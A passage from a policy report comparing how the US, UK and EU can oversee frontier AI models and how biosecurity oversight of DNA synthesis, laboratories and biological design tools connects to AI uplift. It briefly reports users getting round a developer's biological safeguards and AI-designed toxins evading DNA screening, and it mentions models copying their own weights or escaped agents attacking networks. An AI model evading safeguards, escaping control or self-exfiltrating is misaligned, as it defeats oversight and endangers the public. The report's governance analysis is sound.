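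The Federation of American Scientists is more worried about errors. If the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, nobody with technical knowledge can catch a mistake. There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a hospital network or power company that wants early access cannot find out whether it qualifies.

The critics describe the system as both too weak and too coercive, and both complaints can be true. The government has strong influence over developers at the moment because none of them wants to fight it, and it exercises that influence with few of the published standards or rights of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. The influence is also fragile, because a developer with enough money and a strong view of its rights could challenge the next "is informed" letter in court. Judging by the Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review analyses,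 it would have a good chance of winning. If it won, the government would have to rely on agreements that any company can leave.

Anthropic said in a statement on the night of the June order that it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process that Congress has written into law.

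## What powers do the UK and the EU have over the model itself?

The UK government can test frontier models better than almost any other government, but only when developers agree, and no UK law lets an official block a release because a model is dangerous. The EU has such a law, the AI Act, which puts duties on the companies behind the most capable models and lets the European Commission demand access, require changes and take a model off the European market. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office, one of its departments, and has held all of them only since 2 August 2026.

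### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023, and it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for most of the time since. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI and responsibility for AI strategy go to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government leads on strategy. Responsibility for online safety and disinformation went to the expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The people who test models and the people who make policy on online manipulation used to work in the same department, and now answer to different ministers.

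AISI has put its budget at £66 million a year, and it has far more money and staff than CAISI, its US counterpart. The most recent Budget added £500 million for AI and cyber security, which AISI shares with work on AI-powered cyber defences and on protecting schools, hospitals and local councils.

AISI's main work is testing models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and with attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its open-source testing software. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

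The institute also has good connections within government, and few technical bodies can get a warning to a head of government as quickly. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber defence, and contributes to regulators' work. Transformer reported in summer 2026 that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) published the exchange.

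But AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, and in September 2026 its supply of models was interrupted. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official partly justified it to Politico by saying that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI.

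The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the same day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. During that time, no British minister or regulator had a legal means of obtaining the models, and the UK regained access because the US reversed its decision.

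AISI therefore has capacity without authority. Because it relies on developers' goodwill, it may also be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them. There is no direct evidence that AISI has softened a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

### Sector regulators and the missing bill

The UK has no general AI statute. It relies on regulators to enforce existing law in fields such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. These regulators can act against AI products. In October 2023, for example, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, issued a preliminary notice against Snap over its My AI chatbot. It warned that Snap might have to stop offering the chatbot to UK users until the company had properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap did a fuller assessment, and the regulator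 closed the case in 2024.

A UK regulator can therefore threaten to take an AI product off the market, but it has to find a breach of the law it enforces. Helping someone culture a pathogen, for example, does not breach data protection law. A government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) said ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" as AI develops.

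Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. No bill to create those rules has followed. In a letter of 23 September 2026 to the chair of a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, several of which correspond closely to the four powers. On information, the UK has no statutory right of access to models and no duty to report incidents. On conditions, it has no controls on training or internal use, and developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. No one has the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also calls for stronger safeguards where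 a release is irreversible, as with open weights, and for better protection of whistleblowers. It gives less attention to how the state would respond during an incident.

Burnham's proposals of 30 November look similar but are mostly international. He set out four principles, which he wants other governments to adopt while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027:

- people can control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong
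- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards and that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they have no legal duty to do any of this.

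A week later the government rejected a domestic law. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that the UK risked losing access to frontier models if it regulated them. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed making independent pre-release testing a legal requirement, and that officials feared AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his argument that domestic legislation cannot slow the most advanced AI.

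Reynolds has a point about the UK's limited leverage. Most of the leading developers are in the US and China, where UK courts can't reach much of what they do, and the British market is small enough for a company to give up. But the UK lost access in September even though it had passed no law, so voluntary cooperation is not a reliable way to keep access. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Those terms would not cover models that nobody sells in the UK, but they would cover the ones that most British people and companies use.

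The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass, comes closest to filling part of the gap. It would tighten cyber security rules for essential services and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. In October the government said it would explore changes to the bill and the wider regime to cover AI systems that evade human oversight, as well as ways to identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). If it makes these changes, a hospital or water company might have to report that an AI agent had got out of control on its network. However, the bill focuses on service operators, and developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

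The EU did legislate, so its experience offers some evidence on Reynolds's fear. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed the EU's Code of Practice by August 2025 and stayed in the market. The comparison is imperfect because the EU has some 450 million people, more than six times the UK's population, and the UK wants to protect testers' privilege of early access, which is different from having products on sale.

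### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which puts light duties on the providers of most models and heavier ones on the providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale through products built on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

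The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate how much computation a large training run will need before they start it. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model before it exists. No US federal agency or UK body can require such early notice.

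A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept this. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's performance on benchmarks, its autonomy and its number of users.

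These options matter because computation is a poor measure of danger. Developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it. A small model trained on biological data could also be more dangerous in one specific respect than a much larger chatbot, though it is unclear whether such a specialised model would count as "general-purpose". The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The advantage of the threshold is that a company knows how much computation it will use before it trains a model, whereas nobody can measure the model's capability until afterwards.

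### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU has to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have four more duties. They must:

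- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code of Practice supplies it. Independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office another adequate way of doing so. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

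Signatories write a framework setting out the levels of risk they would accept. For each model they then analyse the risks, test the model, add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable by their own criteria. If it isn't, they have promised not to go ahead. They send the AI Office a report, normally by the time they release the model. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified one.

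The table compares the Code's four specified risks with the four threat models.

| Risk in the Code | What it covers | Difference from the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier to cause, or worse | Broader |
| Loss of control | People no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Broader |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Leaves out much small-scale crime |
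| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Leaves out most fraud against one ordinary person |

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The Code's four named risks have a basis in the preamble to the AI Act, which mentions help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and disinformation. A company that did not sign the Code would therefore find it hard to argue that it had no responsibility for these risks.

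### What the AI Office can order

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. It has delegated this work to the AI Office. A developer therefore deals with one supervisor instead of 27 national ones, and no member state can attract developers by being lenient.

The process can begin with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, an alert from the scientific panel, or the AI Office's own monitoring. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if there may be a systemic risk to investigate, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. AISI gets comparable access only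 if the developer agrees.

The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the developer provides false information or refuses access to the model.

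The developer has a right to see the Commission's preliminary findings and reply before it is fined, and it can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The US order against Fable 5 gave the developer no comparable rights. It also took effect within hours, and the EU procedure is not designed to work that quickly.

Set against the four powers, the UK and EU bodies look very different.

| Power | AISI | UK sector regulators | AI Office |
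|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Only by agreement | Yes, within their own field | Yes, including access to the model |
| Set conditions | No | Yes, within their own field | Yes, through the Act's duties and orders to reduce a risk |
| Stop a release | No | Only for a breach of the law they enforce | Yes, for the EU market |
| Respond to an incident | Technical advice | Within their own field | Receives reports and can require the developer to act |

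### The first months of enforcement

The duties on developers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines for breaking them. The Commission said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith and would help them comply. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models and order changes took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

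Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will enforce these rules. Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that formal cases will be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine in December 2025. A frontier model may be obsolete sooner than that. The AI Office's informal influence could therefore matter more than its fines, since a developer that expects to release a new model every few months has good reason to keep a good relationship with the office.

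The Commission can also expect opposition from the US government if it orders an American company to withdraw a model. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American firms. The Commission has replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to all companies, wherever they are based. That is legally correct, but it leaves developers unsure whether the Commission would go through with a recall during a trade dispute.

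The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, leaves the central duties on models unchanged. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in May 2026. It mainly delays the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. It also gives the AI Office supervision of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same body can then examine both a chatbot and the model underneath, which removes one of the splits that make AI risks hard to see.

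### Does one remit close the gap?

On paper, the AI Office comes closer than any US or UK body to covering all four threat models. A team that tests a model for biological uplift can share results with colleagues who test it for hacking or deception, and if they find something serious, the Office itself can act on it. But there are several reasons to doubt that this is enough.

**Staff.** In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 employees. Only some of them supervise frontier models, because the Office also funds research, promotes AI in industry and health care, and helps apply the rest of the Act. AISI has a narrower job and can put most of its staff on it. But the Act allows the Office to use outside help. The scientific panel has up to 60 experts, and in 2025 the Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on evaluating the Code's four risks. The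 Act also makes developers do most of the testing themselves, so the Office more often has to check their work than repeat it.

This reply is convincing for routine supervision, but less so for a disputed case, where a developer with hundreds of specialists insists that its model is safe. Contractors can run tests, but officials have to decide whether the results justify a recall and defend that decision in court. The AI Office has more authority than AISI but probably less capacity to use it.

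**National security.** Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system sold for both civilian and military use remains covered, so a commercial frontier model is still subject to the Act if an army buys it.

The larger problem is that national intelligence services hold much of what governments know about who wants to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the Act gives the AI Office no general right to see it. AISI and CAISI can work directly with their countries' security agencies. The Commission can argue that it had no choice, since only a treaty change could give the EU responsibility for national security, and that member states are free to share what they know. Whether they share it in time will depend more on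 trust between officials than on the Act.

**Models outside the EU market.** The rules on general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They do not cover a model that a company keeps for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Act also generally excludes research and development before a product reaches the market. If Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations when Anthropic announced it, it was not on the EU market at that point, but a thief or an escaped agent could still have used it to attack a European network.

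The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a model's life as beginning with the main training run, and the Code requires signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout that life. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU therefore has to consider its dangers well before launch. But the AI Office has no express power to stop a training run, and a developer that never intends to sell a model in Europe has no such duties to the EU. California goes further on this point by asking for summaries of the risks from internal use. The EU cannot regulate everything that happens in a laboratory in San Francisco, as European legislators would probably point out, but people in Europe might still be exposed to a risk that no institution there is responsible for.

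The AI Office also cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

**Emergency response.** The AI Office learns about incidents from developers. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss does not normally qualify. The Code goes somewhat further by including serious breaches of a model's cyber security, such as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. It gives signatories these deadlines for a first report:

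| Incident | Deadline after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Five days is a long time to wait for a report if a model is running on computers its developer does not control. A sensible developer would report before the deadline, but the Code does not require it to. Once the report arrives, the AI Office can press the developer to fix or withdraw the model, but it has no police, emergency clinicians or cyber response teams of its own. Member states have those, and the EU treaties let the Union support and coordinate national civil protection but not take it over.

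Defenders of this division argue that national authorities know their own hospitals and power networks, and that the EU already has arrangements for coordinating them in a crisis. But the Act doesn't settle how quickly a warning should get from the AI Office to the authority that needs it. It requires developers to inform national authorities "as appropriate", and a developer may not know during an incident which of the 27 member states' authorities that means.

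## Who is responsible when a model helps someone make a biological weapon?

No institution in the US, the UK or the EU is responsible for following the risk from the AI model to the laboratory. The bodies that test models and the bodies that control pathogens developed separately and mostly answer to different ministers, so a warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may not pass easily between them. Making such a weapon is a serious crime in the US, the UK and the EU's member states, so the police can act once they suspect someone of it.

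### How much help do models give?

In early 2025 AI models began to beat specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own fields, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests did not measure whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

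In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with basic laboratory tasks. It randomly gave 153 novices either AI models or the internet alone and had them work on the tasks for eight weeks. The models made no clear difference to the main result: 5.2% of the people who had them completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The group with models probably got further through the intermediate steps, with the researchers putting the probability of a positive effect at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and today's models are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

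The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two results are compatible, because models seem to help a lot with working out what to do, and in 2025 they helped much less with doing it.

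Developers restrict their own products because of this risk. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic scientific training. In September 2026, it reported that some users had got round its biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

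Some biologists doubt that the danger is close. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, said in June 2026 that biology remains complex and that she was not seeing chatbots produce genuinely new ideas, according to Legis1 (2026), a service that covers Congress. The Congressional Research Service says that a biological design produced by AI may not work, and that someone has to make and test it to find out. Both points are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot will soon invent a new weapon, but weaker reasons to dismiss uplift, since a novice doesn't need a new idea to copy a known weapon.

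### The conversation with the model

Suppose a man who studied some biology at university but has no laboratory job questions a commercial model for several weeks. He then orders DNA and sets up equipment in a rented unit, and people nearby later fall ill. The table shows which public bodies are involved at each stage.

| Stage | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from a model | CAISI, California | AISI | AI Office |
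| DNA order | NIST, research funders, FBI | No regulator, only government guidance | National authorities, if the Biotech Act becomes law |
| Laboratory work | Select Agent Program, research funders | Home Office, police, Health and Safety Executive | National authorities |
| Outbreak | State health departments, the health department, FBI, Homeland Security | UK Health Security Agency, police | National authorities, with EU support |

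During the first stage, only the developer can see what is happening. The AI Office can order better safeguards, and CAISI and AISI can test them with the developer's agreement, but none of the three would normally learn about this man.

The developer can close the account of a user who seems to be planning a biological attack, but the user can open one with a competitor or download an open model. The developer can also tell the police. US privacy law allows a company to hand over a customer's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. Online services in the US must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but they have no similar federal duty to report a user who seems to be planning a biological attack. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that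 threatens life, though it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. In the UK, it can be an offence to withhold information that one believes could help prevent an act of terrorism.

The people Anthropic caught were scientists. One drawback of a stricter duty to report is that an agency receiving every such case would have to find the rare dangerous user among many researchers and students.

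### The DNA order

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order from a sequence the customer sends. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders under a common protocol.

The US government first made screening a condition of its research grants. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a framework for anyone receiving federal life-sciences funding. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness arm, recipients could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from providers that followed the framework.

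In May 2025 President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office took 18 months. As late as July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether OSTP had finished, according to Legis1. In the meantime, researchers and suppliers had a framework that the government had said it would change, but no text of the new version.

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and run every order of 50 or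 more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through software that NIST has verified. Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop synthesis machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

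The government will therefore hold all four powers, in some form, over federally funded buyers. But the man in the example takes no federal money, so the policy does not bind him. His supplier may screen him anyway, because a company with both federally funded and private customers may find it easier to screen them all. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

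Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the policy while pointing to its limits. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agrees that the policy will make misuse harder, but finds important terms vague and thinks a determined person could get round the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them, but does not require it.

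NIST may also lack the capacity to do its job. It has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners within a short time and "subject to the availability of funding". Endy said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money.

Only Congress can extend the duty to the whole market. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials asked it to do so in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies also backed the letter. Several bills have been proposed.

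| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Have the Commerce Department write binding screening rules for the whole US market | Introduced January 2026, referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 10197 | Also tighten the security of DNA synthesis | Introduced August 2026, referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 3029 | Fund NIST research and a consortium to inform screening standards | Not law by mid-November 2026 |
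| S. 4363 | Make the next national biodefence assessment cover engineered biology and out-of-date authorities | Not law by mid-November 2026 |
| S. 4069 | Have NIST set standards that make biological data ready for use in AI | Not law by mid-November 2026 |

All five bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. NTI is already planning for the next Congress and wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to merge the two bills.

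S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, goes furthest. Besides compulsory screening, the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests of suppliers and a review of biosecurity powers across the government, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of such laws. Senator Cotton's office lists large synthesis companies among its supporters, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Their support makes commercial sense, since firms that screen must now compete with firms that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, and the companies' support gives that warning some substance. H.R. 3029 would add to NIST's expertise without giving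 anyone power over suppliers, and S. 4069 is mainly about helping AI research.

In October 2024, the UK's science department published guidance for suppliers and customers of synthetic DNA. It recommends that suppliers screen both the sequence and the buyer, but it is not legally binding. Ministers would need legislation to give a regulator the power to inspect suppliers or stop a sale. The same department housed AISI, so the department's break-up also affects any link there was between testing models and screening DNA.

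The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of it aims to help the biotechnology industry grow, but its biosecurity provisions cover "biotechnology products of concern", which include certain synthetic DNA and benchtop machines. Sellers would have to report suspicious transactions and check that customers have a legitimate need, and national authorities would enforce these duties. The duties would apply regardless of who funds the research, so they would cover the private buyers that the American policy misses. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

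Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers. That is plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that sells only to private customers in its own country would not have this incentive.

### In the laboratory

The US strictly regulates a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly. A laboratory must register to hold any of them and must report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors can visit, demand records and suspend the registration. The programme therefore has all four powers over registered laboratories. Beyond this programme, the Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable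 penalties.

Holding a listed agent without permission is a crime, but someone making a biological weapon in a rented unit would not register, and inspectors have no reason to visit a laboratory that nobody knows about. Officials also list agents by name, so the list cannot include an agent that does not exist yet.

Oversight of research in general is tied to federal funding, as DNA screening is. On 20 July 2026 OSTP approved the policy described in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the rules of 2024. The new policy bars federal money for certain dangerous experiments and expands independent review of others, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. This method is practical because a president can attach conditions to grants without waiting for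 Congress, but a laboratory funded by investors or by its owner's savings can often stay outside the rules.

In the UK, anyone who keeps a pathogen or toxin on the security list must notify the Home Office, whoever funds their work and whether they work in a university, a company or a garage. The police can inspect the premises and require better security, and the Home Secretary can order the holder to dispose of the material. The Health and Safety Executive separately regulates work with genetically modified organisms and can stop unsafe work. In the EU, national authorities have similar duties under common rules on biological agents at work and on genetically modified microorganisms. The Commission does not inspect laboratories. Both systems depend on people notifying the authorities, or on the police finding those who fail to do so.

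Automated laboratories are a further problem because they let customers run experiments remotely without owning equipment or, perhaps, knowing how to use it. In *Bio x AI*, a collection of proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, Tessa Alexanian recommended guidance under which these laboratories would check their customers and the experiments they request. She noted that large companies already did some of this, but without a common standard. The November 2026 policy does not obviously fill the gap. It would cover an automated laboratory that took federal money, but only its purchases, and it deals mainly with DNA and the machines that make it.

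### After people fall ill

Many bodies have the power to respond to an outbreak. In the US, state health departments hold most quarantine powers within their borders. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of the federal health department, helps them investigate and can act to stop disease spreading between states. The FBI leads the criminal investigation. The Department of Homeland Security runs BioWatch, a network of air samplers in large cities, although the administration proposed in 2025 to break up the office in charge of it.

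The UK Health Security Agency investigates outbreaks in England and works with its counterparts elsewhere in the UK, while counter-terrorism police pursue any suspect. EU member states treat patients and impose restrictions themselves. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control gives them scientific advice. The Commission can formally recognise a public health emergency, which allows joint measures such as emergency purchasing.

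The responsible institutions' capacity to act is less certain than their authority. FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, the administration is reviving biosecurity work years after cutting the departments concerned.

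The health bodies are unlikely to discover that a model was involved. A doctor who sees an unusual group of cases has no reason to suspect a chatbot and no right to its records. Police can get those records through a court, but usually only after they have a suspect. If the model is still helping other people make weapons, the AI Office can order the developer to restrict it in the EU. The nearest American equivalent is an export-control letter like the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, which would have the same legal weaknesses. British officials could only ask the developer to restrict the model.

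### Between the model and the materials

A supplier that refuses a dangerous order protects the public whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, and this is the best argument for spending effort on materials first. But screening depends on recognising what is dangerous, and AI can make that harder, so the bodies that control DNA and pathogens may need to understand AI too. In 2025 Microsoft found that toxic protein sequences generated by AI could pass suppliers' checks (Pappas, *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*). Software patches reduced the weakness, but only because a private company had looked for it.

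In the US, a public body could now do this work more systematically. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, is also responsible for setting DNA screening standards and trying to evade the screening. If CAISI found that a model could design sequences that screeners miss, NIST could change the standard. This may be the best connection between the oversight of models and the oversight of materials in any of the three jurisdictions. But NIST cannot make a developer fix the model, and two other departments run the Select Agent Program. Legis1 concludes that no federal agency has clear authority where AI, biological research and synthetic biology meet.

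Information about individual people is harder to connect. Under the new policy, the FBI will receive reports of flagged DNA orders. It may also get a tip from an AI developer, but developers are not required to send one. A slightly odd conversation with a model and a slightly odd DNA order might each look harmless, and only someone who saw both would have grounds to investigate. Matching them systematically would require monitoring many innocent scientists, so legislators may have good reasons not to set up such a system. At present, whether anyone makes the connection depends mostly on what a company chooses to report.

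The separation between institutions is a bigger problem in the UK and the EU. In the UK, the Home Office and the Health and Safety Executive, which deal with laboratories, are separate from AISI, and neither AISI nor any regulator can require a DNA supplier to do anything. In the EU, the AI Office has power over the developer, but the Biotech Act would give national authorities power over suppliers, so a warning about new sequences would have to go from one EU office to the authorities of 27 countries.

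### Biological design tools

The question also covers biological design tools, specialised AI models that scientists train on data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, mostly to design medicines and study how living things work. These tools might let an expert make something not found in nature, whereas a chatbot might make a novice more competent. In a *Science* paper from August 2026, researchers used a design tool to create new viruses that infect only bacteria. The tool's developers had kept viruses that infect plants or animals out of its training data. Pappas notes that such precautions were largely voluntary, that the model is open-source, and that others have already adapted it for different tasks.

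Most rules for frontier models do not cover specialised biological design tools. California and New York set their thresholds above the amount of computation these tools normally need. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that produces only DNA sequences would normally not meet the second condition. The Act also excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. In the UK, nobody could require a developer to submit a biological design tool for testing.

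The US government briefly had a power over biological design tools under President Biden's executive order, which President Trump later revoked. The order's reporting duty applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the computation threshold for other models. The two policies of 2026 barely touch design tools. The July policy applies when someone plans to make a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not prohibit purely computational work, including building the software, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. The November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the tools' developers.

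There have been many proposals. In the Federation of American Scientists' collection, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose found no public evidence that anyone had evaluated or red-teamed these tools. They proposed that the energy and homeland security departments run a joint testing programme, with $2 million to start it and about $10 million a year for a secure place to run the tests. Oliver Crook preferred self-governance led by the National Institutes of Health, with developers completing a checklist for their institutions. His scheme would be cheaper and easier to accept, but would work best on researchers who already want to be careful.

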